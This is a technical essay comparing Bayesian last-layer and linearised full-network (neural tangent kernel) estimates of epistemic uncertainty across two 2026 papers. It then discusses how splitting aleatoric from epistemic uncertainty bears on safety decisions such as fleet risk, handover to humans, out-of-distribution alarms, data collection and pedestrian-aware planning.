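A Bayesian last layer leaves out the variance that comes from not knowing the earlier weights. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reach different conclusions about how much this matters. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that Bayesian last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and they propose a correction. Wilson and colleagues find that treating the earlier layers as uncertain too brings no practical benefit. Both papers use the same approximation for uncertainty about the earlier layers.

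### A network linearised around its trained weights

Let $\hat\theta$ be all the trained weights of a network and $J(x)$ its gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. For weights $\theta$ close to $\hat\theta$,

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\hat\theta}(x)+J(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it can be a complicated function of $x$. So the exact formulas for Bayesian linear regression apply, with $J(x)$ in place of the features.

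The gradient has two parts. The derivative with respect to a final-layer weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, so this part of $J(x)$ is the familiar $\phi(x)$. Call the derivatives with respect to the earlier weights $g(x)$. If every weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs is

$$k(x,x')=\tau^2\big[\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')+g(x)^\top g(x')\big].$$

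A kernel is a function that gives this covariance for any two inputs. The full sum is the neural tangent kernel, and the first term alone is the kernel of a Bayesian last layer.

In a network with one hidden unit and output $w\max(0,ux)$, trained to $w=3$ and $u=1$, the output's derivative for positive $x$ is $x$ with respect to $w$ and $3x$ with respect to $u$. With $\tau^2=1$, the last-layer kernel is $xx'$ and the full kernel is $10xx'$. After one training example at $x=1$ with noise variance 1, the between-model variance at $x=2$ is 2 if only $w$ is uncertain and about 3.6 if both weights are.

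### Why adding weights cannot lower the variance

The law of total variance explains why the second number is larger. Write the linearised function, apart from its fixed trained prediction, as $a(x)+b(x)$, where $a$ comes from the final-layer weights and $b$ from the earlier ones. The two are independent under the prior. Conditioning on the whole function $b$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid D)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid b,D)\mid D\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid b,D]\mid D\big).$$

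If we know $b$, we can subtract it from the training outcomes, which leaves an ordinary regression on $\phi(x)$. The variance in that regression does not depend on the outcomes, so it is the same for every $b$. The first term therefore equals the variance of the Bayesian last layer. The second term cannot be negative, so at equal noise and equal prior variance, adding an independent kernel never lowers the between-model variance.

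This result is stronger than the one the law gives for a real network. In the example with two settings of the earlier layers, the last-layer variance was 6 at one setting and 1 at the other, so the last-layer variance could be too high. Linearisation rules this out by keeping the features fixed at their trained values.

The inequality also depends on both models having the same prior variance per weight. In the one-unit network, a last layer with a prior variance of 10 has the same kernel as the full linearised network, so it gives the same variance at every positive input. With a prior variance of 100, it gives a variance of 3.96 at $x=2$, which is more than the full linearised network gives.

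### Adding the earlier layers by projection

For a large network, exact inference with the full kernel is too expensive, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues approximate it by predicting the earlier gradients from the last-layer features. They choose the matrix $A$ that makes $A\phi(x)$ as close as possible to $g(x)$ over the training inputs, by least squares. With unit prior variances, replacing $g(x)$ by $A\phi(x)$ in the kernel gives

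$$\phi(x)^\top\big(I+A^\top A\big)\phi(x').$$

This is the kernel of a Bayesian last layer whose weights have prior covariance $I+A^\top A$ instead of $I$. The correction for the missing layers is therefore a wider prior on the final one. They prove that the corrected variance is never below that of the plain last layer, since $A^\top A$ can only add variance. Once $A$ is known, prediction takes no more computation than with the plain last layer. They can also estimate $A$ and the posterior from a random subset of the training data, with a proven error bound that does not grow with the size of the full dataset.

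The new variance can be larger than the plain last layer's variance and still be inaccurate. With a bias added, the one-unit network's output is $w\max(0,ux+b)$, where $b$ is trained to 0. There is still one training example, at $x=1$. The table gives the between-model variance for three choices of which earlier weights are uncertain.

| Uncertain earlier weights | Query | Last layer | Linearised network | Projection |
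|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $x=2$ | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| $u$ and $b$ | $x=0.1$ | 0.005 | 4.1 | 0.0095 |
| $b$ | $x=3$ | 4.5 | 4.9 | 8.2 |

The projection gives the exact variance in the first row, captures almost none of it in the second and overestimates it in the third. It reproduces the gradient exactly at the training input in all three. The errors arise because the relationship between $g$ and $\phi$ at the query differs from the one at the training input.

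Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues bound the error in the variance by how much of the gradients the projection misses on the training inputs and on the test inputs. They show that a few directions account for most of the full kernel in their regression and image networks, and suggest that the projection should therefore miss little on either set of inputs. But they also point out that the last-layer features may not be able to express those directions.

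The projection cannot repair feature collapse either, because its variance depends on the input only through $\phi(x)$. A wet road and a dry road with the same features still receive the same variance. The full linearised network may distinguish them, because the gradients for earlier weights also depend on the activations of earlier layers. But in a ReLU network, it cannot distinguish between inputs that give every unit in the last hidden layer a negative pre-activation. For these inputs, a small change to an earlier weight does not affect the output, so those gradients are zero as well.

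### Regression, unfamiliar wine and a bandit

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared the projection with other methods on five regression datasets, averaging over 20 random seeds. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better.

| Method | Boston housing | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 1.03 |
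| Projection | 2.61 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Variational last layer | 2.75 | 3.19 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.98 |

The projection beat the plain last layer on every dataset, although the improvement on Boston housing is doubtful. In a separate subsampling test, the projection scored 2.79 on Boston housing at every sample size from 50 to 90 per cent of the data, no better than the plain last layer. The gains on concrete and energy persisted in that test.

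The next test was to recognise unfamiliar inputs. The networks learned to predict the quality of red wines, so their uncertainty should be higher for white wines. The AUROC was 0.88 for the plain last layer, 0.96 for the projection and 0.95 for the variational last layer.

The largest difference came from the wheel bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. Each round of the wheel bandit presents a random point in a disc and offers five actions. One action gives a moderate reward anywhere. The other four can give a much higher reward, but only near the rim, where the best choice depends on the point's position. At the hardest setting, this high-reward region is about 2 per cent of the disc. The learner uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a possible reward for each action from its posterior and takes the action with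 the highest draw.

Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best action, scaled here so that choosing at random scores 100. At the hardest setting, regret was 55.8 for the plain last layer, 21.8 for the projection and 24.4 for the variational last layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took the 24.4 figure from Harrison and colleagues. At the easiest setting, the scores were 1.20, 0.48 and 0.46, in the same order.

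The variational result complicates the argument that the plain method fails because it leaves out uncertainty about the earlier layers. A variational last layer leaves out that uncertainty too, yet its regret was less than half the plain method's at every difficulty level. We cannot tell from the scores which effect of joint training made the difference.

### A theory of random networks

Wilson and colleagues first compare the last-layer and full kernels theoretically, using marginal likelihood. They analyse networks with random, untrained weights as the number of examples, the number of inputs and the width of every layer grow in fixed proportion.

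The outcomes in this analysis are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. No model can predict such outcomes, so the lowest possible average negative log marginal likelihood is their entropy, 1.42 nats per example. Wilson and colleagues prove that both kernels approach this minimum when the network's width is much larger than the number of examples in the dataset, provided each kernel has the right prior variance.

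The two prior variances differ. In this limit, the training examples are unrelated to one another under each kernel. The best prior variance makes the function's variance and the noise variance add up to 1. The full kernel is larger, so it needs less variance per weight. For a network with three hidden layers, their formula implies that it needs at most a quarter as much. Here the kernels differ only in scale, as in the one-unit network.

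The exception is when examples far outnumber the units in each layer. A last layer has only as many adjustable weights as features, so it cannot fit a million unrelated outcomes independently. With a noise variance of 0.1, the limiting formula gives the last layer a loss of 4.77 nats per example, while the full kernel can still reach 1.42. This is common in practice. For example, the ResNet-50 image classifier has 2,048 final features, and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.

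By the same formula, though, the last layer would also score 1.42 if its noise variance were 1. It would then attribute all the variation to noise, which is correct for these outcomes. The full kernel gets the same score with a noise variance of 0.1 and attributes the other 90 per cent of the variance to an unknown function. Two models can therefore have the same marginal likelihood but divide the variance between noise and the unknown function in nearly opposite ways.

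### What changes after training

Wilson and colleagues then trained networks and computed both kernels from the trained weights. The last layer's disadvantage disappeared, and its marginal likelihood was now higher than the full network's. They found the same on simulated data, two image datasets and several regression datasets. They suggest that the earlier disadvantage was an artefact of random weights.

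The formula for the marginal likelihood suggests a less interesting reason. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, $s^2$ the noise variance and $r$ the differences between the outcomes and the prior mean. Up to a constant, the negative log marginal likelihood is

$$\tfrac12\,r^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}r+\tfrac12\log\det(K+s^2I).$$

For the trained networks, Wilson and colleagues used the network's own predictions as the prior mean. As the network fits its training data, $r$ goes to zero and only the determinant term remains. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus another kernel, so its determinant is at least as large as the last-layer kernel's. If both use the same prior variance, the last layer is therefore certain to score better once the fit is close enough. Most of these comparisons did use the same prior variance.

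With $r$ at zero, a model with $K=0$, which has no epistemic uncertainty, would do even better. This comparison uses the training outcomes twice, first to set the mean and then to judge the variance around it. The comparison is weak evidence that the earlier layers contribute nothing to uncertainty about new inputs.

### Nine regression datasets, eight image tasks and GPT-2

The experiments are stronger evidence. They use a sampling method from *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025), which adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights, retrains the linearised network on the same data, and repeats this with fresh noise. The retrained copies differ because the noise survives where the data do not determine the weights, just as the initial weights did in Young's linear ensembles. The last-layer version perturbs and retrains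 only the final layer's weights.

When examples outnumber features, the training data may determine every weight in the last layer, and copies fully trained from different initial weights would then agree everywhere. In practice, some combinations of the trained features barely vary over the training data, and gradient descent adjusts the weights on these combinations so slowly that the copies keep their initial differences. How much the copies disagree therefore depends partly on when training stops.

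The last layer had a better average log-likelihood than the full network on seven of nine regression datasets and a worse one on the other two. Most of the differences were smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The clearest difference was on a large dataset of songs, where the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.40 for the last layer and 0.65 for the full network.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether a classifier's uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones that it classified correctly. The table gives the AUROC, with mutual information as the score, for the six of their eight image tasks that used the larger networks.

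| Training images | Last layer | Linearised network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| House numbers | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 0.918 | 0.895 | not run |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither linearised model is consistently better. That is fair for their measures as a whole, but on this measure the full network did better in five of the six tasks, usually by about a percentage point. The last layer did better in four of the six at finding the network's own mistakes on familiar images. The earlier layers may therefore help slightly with unfamiliar inputs in particular, where features learned from the training data are least reliable.

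The final test used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The variance of its predictions identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.842 for the full network and 0.823 for the last layer. The difference is within the variation over five runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55, and 21 gigabytes of memory instead of 71.

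### How each paper set the prior variance

Both papers ran regression tests on the concrete, energy, power and wine datasets. The projection beat the plain last layer on all four, while the full linearised network beat the last layer only on wine. The comparisons differ because Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested their projection rather than the full linearised network, except in a one-dimensional illustration. The papers' methods also differ in another way that could explain much of the disagreement.

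Wilson and colleagues tuned the scale of the variance separately for each method, and for regression they searched for the scale that gave the best calibration on validation data. In a one-dimensional example, they multiplied the full network's variance by 200 and the last layer's by 2,000 to suit the problem. Because the last layer needed ten times as much prior variance, they too would have found its error bars narrower than the full network's at a common scale.

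Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues gave each weight a prior variance of 1 in both the plain last layer and the projection. They describe tuning the noise variance but not the prior variance. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, like the one in their bandit experiment, has about 11,000 weights, about 100 of them in the last layer. With equal variance per weight, the full network starts with far more uncertainty about the function than the last layer alone. Whether the comparison is fair depends on whether an engineer's prior beliefs are about individual weights or about the function those weights produce.

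Tuning the noise does not make up for a prior that is too narrow. With a single feature that always equals 1 and $n$ training examples, the between-model variance is

$$\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+n/s^2}.$$

This is close to $s^2/n$ when there are many examples, so the prior hardly matters, and it equals $\tau^2$ when there are none, whatever the noise. Validation data from familiar inputs can therefore help set the noise variance, but they provide little information about how wide the error bars should be for unfamiliar inputs. The same limitation applies to the scales that Wilson and colleagues chose using validation data.

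### Size and ranking

An AUROC depends only on how a method ranks inputs, so multiplying every variance by ten would leave it unchanged. In regression, the prior variance cannot affect the AUROC of the sampling method of Wilson and colleagues, because their model has no noise and the prior variance only scales every variance by the same factor. With noise in the model, the prior variance can also change the ranking, so it may have contributed to the wine result, 0.88 against 0.96.

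In the earlier two-feature example, all 99 training inputs had features (1, 0) and the noise variance was 1. With a prior variance of 1, the between-model variance is 0.81 for a query with features (9, 0) and 0.64 for one with features (0, 0.8). With a prior variance of 100, these become 0.82 and 64. Only the wider prior gives the higher variance to the second query, about which the data provide no information. A plain last layer with a wider prior might therefore have detected the white wines better.

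A wider prior cannot always correct the ranking. In the one-unit network with an uncertain bias, the last layer's variance is proportional to $x^2$ for every prior variance, so it is always lower at 0.1 than at the training input. The full linearised network reverses this ranking, with a variance of 4.1 at 0.1 and 0.95 at the training input. Only experiments can show whether real networks resemble this case or the one without a bias, and the image results suggest that the rankings usually differ only a little.

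The method used to compute the last-layer posterior can matter more than whether the earlier layers contribute. When Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, the projection raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 0.62 to 0.65. A last-layer Laplace approximation on the same trained network scored 0.55, although it is also a Gaussian posterior on the final layer.

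### When uncertainty decides what to observe

In the bandit, the size of the variance directly affects how often the learner tries an action. Suppose the safe action is known to give a reward of 1.2, and the learner's estimate for another action is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The learner chooses the other action only when it draws a value at least four standard deviations above that estimate, which happens about once in 30,000 rounds. If the variance is ten times larger, it happens about once in ten rounds. The ranking of the two actions by uncertainty is the same in both cases, but with the smaller variance the learner will hardly ever try the other action, and so will not discover that its estimate was too low.

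The learner also cannot correct the scale with validation data in the usual way. Its choices determine which rewards it observes, and a learner that is too confident collects almost no data from the actions it has ruled out. Wilson and colleagues tested only on fixed datasets, where an error in the variance does not affect which data the model receives next, so their results do not conflict with the bandit scores.

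The bandit scores leave open whether the earlier layers are necessary. The projection is itself a last layer with a wider prior, so a plain last layer with a larger prior variance might have explored just as well. Comparing the two with the prior variance tuned for each would help settle this, but neither paper reports such a comparison for the bandit. For now, the safest reading is that an untuned last layer can explore far too little, and that at least two methods, the projection and joint training, can fix this.

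### Deep ensembles in the two comparisons

Both linearised models describe small changes around one trained network. A Bayesian last layer can reweight the existing features, and the full linearised network can also adjust them slightly. The members of a deep ensemble start from different seeds and learn different features, and neither linearised model can represent that variation. Wilson and colleagues infer from the similar scores of their two models that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves. Their experiments support this only for features close to those one network learned.

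The ensembles' scores in the same experiments suggest that separate training helps. In all five tasks in the table where Wilson and colleagues could train an ensemble, it detected unfamiliar images better than either linearised model. Its lead over the last layer ranged from 0.009 to 0.051. The ensemble was not always better at finding mistakes on familiar images. On CIFAR-100, its mutual information had an AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.856 for the last layer's.

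The methods differed much more in computing time than in scores. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble took almost 48 hours, the full linearised network under eight minutes and the last layer 34 seconds. The two shorter times exclude training the original network, but training one network would still take far less time than training ten.

The results of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues are more mixed. The ensemble had a better likelihood than the plain last layer on four of the five regression datasets, and a better likelihood than the projection on three. On CIFAR-10, its negative log-likelihood was 0.47, against 0.58 for the plain last layer and 0.56 for the projection. It tied with the projection at 0.65 for detecting CIFAR-100 images. It averaged only 0.80 for detecting house numbers, but the standard error was 0.20, so that score is almost uninformative. Some of the ensemble's advantage in likelihood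 may come from more accurate predictions.

Older evidence has not settled the question, partly because researchers interpret it differently. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2020 experiments by Brosse and colleagues as showing that dropout (randomly switching off units) in the last layer recovers only part of the benefit of a deep ensemble or of dropout throughout the network. Wilson and colleagues cite the same experiments as showing that a Bayesian last layer performs comparably to a full Bayesian neural network.

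### Good scores do not establish the split

None of these scores tests whether a method has divided the variance correctly. Suppose two models predict the same mean stopping distance with a Gaussian predictive distribution of variance 5. In the first model, 4 of that variance comes from noise and 1 from disagreement between candidates. In the second, 1 comes from noise and 4 from disagreement. Both models give the same likelihood for any single stop, but the variance they predict for the average of a hundred stops at the same speed is 1.04 for the first and 4.01 for the second.

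The regression tests of Wilson and colleagues are an extreme case. Their sampling method assumes noiseless outcomes, so all the variance it produces is between-model variance. Tuning its scale on validation data then increases that variance to cover all errors, including those due to noise. A method can be well calibrated this way while counting noise as epistemic uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they model only epistemic uncertainty and that a noise term would allow a fuller comparison.

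Detecting unfamiliar inputs does not test the split either, because a score can rank inputs well without measuring how much it would help to have more data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process was one of the two best methods in the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues. In the image test of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, it had an AUROC of only 0.52 for telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, the lowest of the eight methods and barely better than guessing. The two tests used different data and networks, so their results do not contradict each other, but an engineer who had seen only the second would probably have rejected the method.

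## Using the two parts in safety-critical decisions

For most safety decisions about a single case, the full predictive distribution is enough. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty matters when many cases depend on the same model, or when an engineer has to choose between remedies such as new recordings and a better sensor.

### One car and a hundred cars

Suppose a model predicts that a slow car will stop in 11 feet, with a Gaussian predictive distribution of variance 6, and an obstacle stands 16 feet away. The obstacle is 2.04 standard deviations beyond the mean, so the chance of hitting it is about 2 per cent. This calculation uses only the mean and the total variance, so the answer is the same whether the within-model variance is 5 and the between-model variance is 1, or the other way round.

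If a hundred cars in the same situation rely on this model, they all share its error, while the remaining variation is independent from car to car.

| | 5 within, 1 between | 1 within, 5 between |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given car passes 16 feet | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Expected number of cars that pass 16 feet | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Variance of the average stopping distance | 1.05 | 5.01 |
| Chance that the average exceeds 14 feet | 0.17% | 9% |
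| Chance that at least one car passes 16 feet | 66% | 14% |
| Chance that at least half the cars pass 16 feet | below 0.001% | 1.3% |

The between-model variance is the covariance of two cars' outcomes, so averaging over cars does not reduce it. With a large shared error, the fleet will probably have no collisions, but there is about a 1 in 80 chance that at least half the cars will collide. If the second column is correct and an analyst counts most of the shared error as noise, the analyst will put the chance of an average above 14 feet at 0.17 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

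Insurers face the same problem with buildings in an earthquake zone. Kotha, Bazzurro and Pagani (2018), in *Effects of Epistemic Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard Estimates on Building Portfolio Losses*, write that a defensible estimate of portfolio losses requires considering several alternative models, which means repeating lengthy calculations.

Engineers rarely know the split well. Jiménez and colleagues advise treating the epistemic estimate as a lower bound, which gives a range for the fleet's risk. If the model reports an aleatoric variance of 5 and an epistemic variance of 1, and the total of 6 is right, then the shared part lies between 1 and 6. The variance of the fleet's average therefore lies between 1.05 and 6, and the chance that the average exceeds 14 feet lies between 0.17 and 11 per cent. Repeated stops under the same conditions would narrow the range, because they show how far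 the cars miss in the same direction. Jiménez and colleagues also recommend using several methods together, since each captures different components of the uncertainty.

### What each action needs

Engineers commonly use one of the two parts to guide each action below, but that part is only a proxy for the quantity that determines whether the action is worthwhile.

| Action | Quantity that decides it | Usual stand-in |
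|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | Chance of exceeding the limit | Total variance |
| Hand over to a human | Model's expected loss minus the human's | Total or between-model part |
| Raise an out-of-distribution alarm | How much more probable the input is under unfamiliar conditions than familiar ones | Between-model part |
| Collect more data | Fall in expected loss after retraining | Between-model part |
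| Improve the sensors | Variance that the new reading would explain | Within-model part |

Gillis and Trappenberg note that abstaining and raising an alarm are both decided by comparing a score with a threshold. The choice of score is largely separate from the choice between an ensemble and a Bayesian last layer.

### Handing over to a human

Let $A(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible predictor given input $x$, and let $E(x)$ be the model's regret, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds $A(x)$. The model's expected loss is then $T(x)=A(x)+E(x)$. For squared error, $A(x)$ is the true noise variance and $E(x)$ is the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean. The within-model variance estimates $A(x)$, and the between-model variance estimates $E(x)$.

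If a human would have the same expected loss on every input, the system should hand over the inputs with the largest $T$. If the human knows the true process but sees only what the model sees, the human's expected loss is $A$, so handing over reduces the expected loss by $E$. A human who also sees something the model doesn't, such as a wet road, may have an expected loss below $A$, so a large $A$ can also be a reason to hand over.

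Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, analyse a system that must keep its average loss on the cases it retains below $r$ and its average regret below $\gamma$, while retaining as many cases as possible. They prove that the best rule retains an input when

$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)\le\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1 .$$

This is because, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the limit on loss and $\nu$ for the limit on regret, retaining an input is worthwhile if $\mu(T-r)+\nu(E-\gamma)\le1$. Replacing $T$ by $A+E$ and dividing by $2\mu+\nu$ gives the rule, with $\lambda=(\mu+\nu)/(2\mu+\nu)$. The rule depends on the total $T$ if only the limit on loss matters ($\lambda=1/2$), and on $E$ alone if only the limit on regret matters ($\lambda=1$).

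Suppose one input has $A=9$ and $E=1$, and another has $A=2$ and $E=5$. A rule based on the total, $A+E$, hands over the first input first, while a rule based on regret, $E$, hands over the second input first. The order changes at $\lambda=7/11$. No optimal rule gives the aleatoric part more weight than the epistemic part, so the aleatoric part alone is never the right criterion here.

The true $A$ and $E$ are unknown in practice. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove that ordering inputs by expected loss minimises the average loss on the retained cases, taken over all abstention rates. They therefore recommend ranking inputs by total uncertainty, computed with the application's loss. In their test with a random forest that classified types of forest cover, abstaining by total uncertainty worked best when the uncertainty measure matched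 the loss, and the match mattered most when the loss was the error rate.

A system may not need several candidate models for this purpose. The *probly* benchmark compared methods on ImageNet by how accurate they were on the images they retained. A single ordinary network, which has no between-model part, was highly competitive. Some ensemble-based methods beat it, but evidential networks, single networks that directly output a distribution over forecasts, did consistently worse.

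### Raising an out-of-distribution alarm

Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the density of inputs under familiar conditions and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ their density under unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on testing hypotheses, the best alarm score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} .$$

No other score detects more unfamiliar inputs than this ratio at the same rate of false alarms, but, as Paplhám and colleagues point out, the ratio depends on neither the outcomes nor the loss. A camera image of a car in a colour that never appeared in training is unfamiliar, but every candidate model may correctly predict how the car will stop. The between-model variance would then be low, which is appropriate for a decision about braking.

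Mutual information is still a useful stand-in. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested three epistemic measures: mutual information, which derives from log loss, and measures derived from the Brier score and the zero-one loss, which counts wrong answers. When an ensemble had to detect CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, the AUROC was 0.860 with mutual information, 0.852 with the Brier measure and 0.762 with the zero-one measure. The zero-one measure is zero whenever all the candidates agree on the most probable class, so it misses differences in their confidence. Mutual information also had the highest AUROC with dropout and a Laplace approximation, and on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

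In the probly benchmark, a deep ensemble clearly beat the single network at detecting images very different from ImageNet, but it is far from certain that the best method for detecting unfamiliar images is also the best guide to other actions. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic estimates detected unfamiliar images and by how well they identified regret. On CIFAR-10H, which adds about fifty human labels to each CIFAR-10 test image, the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different.

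An alarm's performance can also depend on the kind of unfamiliar input it was designed for. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested detectors on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The best detector measured an image's distance from the training data in feature space, and they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity. Its advantage vanished when they made the corruptions one level more severe.

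### Collecting more data

The value of a new label is the fall in expected loss that it brings about after retraining. If $R(D)$ is the expected loss, over all the inputs the system will meet, of a model trained on $D$, the value of labelling $x$ is

$$R(D)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[R(D\cup\{(x,y)\})\big].$$

This differs from the regret at $x$, because one label can improve predictions at many inputs. Suppose the squared error due to the model is 100 on icy roads, where one in ten thousand stops happens, and 4 on wet roads, where one in ten does. If a batch of recordings from either surface would halve the error there, the icy batch lowers the average squared error by 0.005 and the wet batch by 0.2. An engineer who considers the icy errors more dangerous has to include that in the loss, because the variance doesn't reflect it.

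Experimental results conflict on which measure is the best proxy for the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, selecting data by mutual information worked better than selecting it by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of that reduction.

Hofman and colleagues also found an epistemic measure best, but theirs was the zero-one measure, which needed the fewest labels to reach a given error rate with small image classifiers. It concentrates on inputs where the candidates disagree about the most probable class, because a label there is most likely to change the answer.

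The probly benchmark found the opposite on two numerical tabular datasets. Selecting data by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting by epistemic uncertainty, and most methods did worse than random selection. No method beat margin sampling, which picks inputs where a single network gives its two most probable classes nearly equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, but the gap was smaller. The probly team suggests this is because noise is high near class boundaries, where labels are useful. Another possible reason is that the learner requested 1,000 labels at a time. Mutual information scores each input separately, so the 1,000 highest-scoring inputs may largely duplicate one another.

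Even a perfect estimate of regret would not reliably show which data to collect. Paplhám and colleagues had several human labels for every image in some datasets, so they could calculate the current model's regret and use it to choose which images to label. Choosing by standard scores, such as the entropy of the same network's predictions, generally worked better. On one group of datasets, choosing by true regret worked about as well as random choice or worse. Before ordering recordings, a team could instead retrain on part of the existing data and measure which additions reduce the held-out error.

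### Improving the sensors

A large within-model variance suggests that the inputs lack information, but it doesn't identify a sensor that would help. If $Z$ is the reading from a proposed sensor, the law of total variance gives its average benefit as

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z,D]\mid x,D\big).$$

In the 5 + 1 example, suppose a road-surface sensor would explain 64 per cent of the within-model variance and nothing else. The expected variance would fall by 3.2, from 6 to 2.8. A sensor whose readings are unrelated to stopping distance would leave it at 6, although the part labelled aleatoric is 5 before either sensor is added.

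Buying a sensor may also be unnecessary if, as in the wet-road example, the camera images contain the relevant information but the features omit it. If the raw images predict the model's held-out errors, retraining the features costs less than buying a sensor. If they do not, the engineer can install a trial sensor on a few cars and fit a model that predicts the errors from its readings.

### Do the two numbers separate?

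These uses assume that each estimate tracks its own kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues ran the first large test of this assumption, with nineteen methods and thirteen tasks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve methods produced a distribution over forecasts, so the entropy split applied to them. The rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

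Mucsányi and colleagues accept that some correlation between the two uncertainties is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so a model trains on fewer of them and should have both higher aleatoric and higher epistemic uncertainty about them. They estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the decomposition formulas. They obtained two scores with a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing the feature-distance method with the uncertainty of an ordinary network.

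Paplhám and colleagues dispute that correlated estimates show a method has failed. On CIFAR-10H, they estimated the true noise from the spread of human labels, and the regret from the gap between a network's prediction and that spread. The two had a correlation of 0.87 because the networks made most of their errors on images that people also found ambiguous. Accurate estimates of noise and regret would therefore be strongly correlated too, so a high correlation alone doesn't prove that a method has failed. The 0.45 was for ImageNet, so both figures can be right.

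A low correlation proves just as little, since two sets of random numbers would also be nearly uncorrelated. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 between its two scores in object tracking and treats this as confirmation that the scores are separate. Its other evidence is more informative. The aleatoric score was higher where the detected outlines of objects were less accurate. The epistemic score fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the networks grew, but disagreement can shrink in larger networks with almost no change in accuracy, as it did in Kirsch's digit classifiers.

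In *JUCAL* (2026), which jointly calibrates the two parts of an ensemble's uncertainty, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets as the training set grew, while the aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. This pattern is expected, but it doesn't establish that either estimate is the right size. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that the epistemic estimate tracked errors, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for correct and incorrect predictions. The aleatoric estimate tracked disagreement between human annotators only on datasets whose labels recorded that disagreement.

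The most direct test is whether having two numbers improves decisions. Under the rule with weight $\lambda$, a method that estimated $A$ and $E$ correctly could make the best trade-off for every $\lambda$. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best trade-offs, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. On most of their datasets, total loss and regret ranked the images almost identically, so one score was enough and the test could not show whether a second would help.

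On the two datasets where the orders clearly differed, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates reduced the shortfall by only 4 and 9 per cent compared with its best single estimate, leaving shortfalls of 0.40 and 0.28. The second estimate has so far contributed little to these decisions, even with weights chosen on the test data. The researchers treat the spread of human labels as the true noise, an assumption that may not hold for a stopping distance or a medical outcome.

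### A robot among pedestrians

Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use an ensemble of three networks to forecast where pedestrians will walk over the next 4.8 seconds. They write out the variance split and label its two terms, but their planner uses only the total. It surrounds each predicted position with a margin equal to the pedestrian's radius plus one standard deviation, and chooses a robot path that stays outside it.

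In a simulation with recorded pedestrian paths, a planner that treated the forecasts as exact collided with a pedestrian. When the planner used the predicted variance, the robot stayed at least 0.92 metres away and took 20 seconds instead of 17.2. The total variance is the right quantity here, because the robot must avoid the pedestrian whatever the source of the uncertainty. Nayak and Eskandarian don't report the spread over runs for this comparison, and the comparison doesn't test whether the ensemble was better than a single network that predicts a variance.

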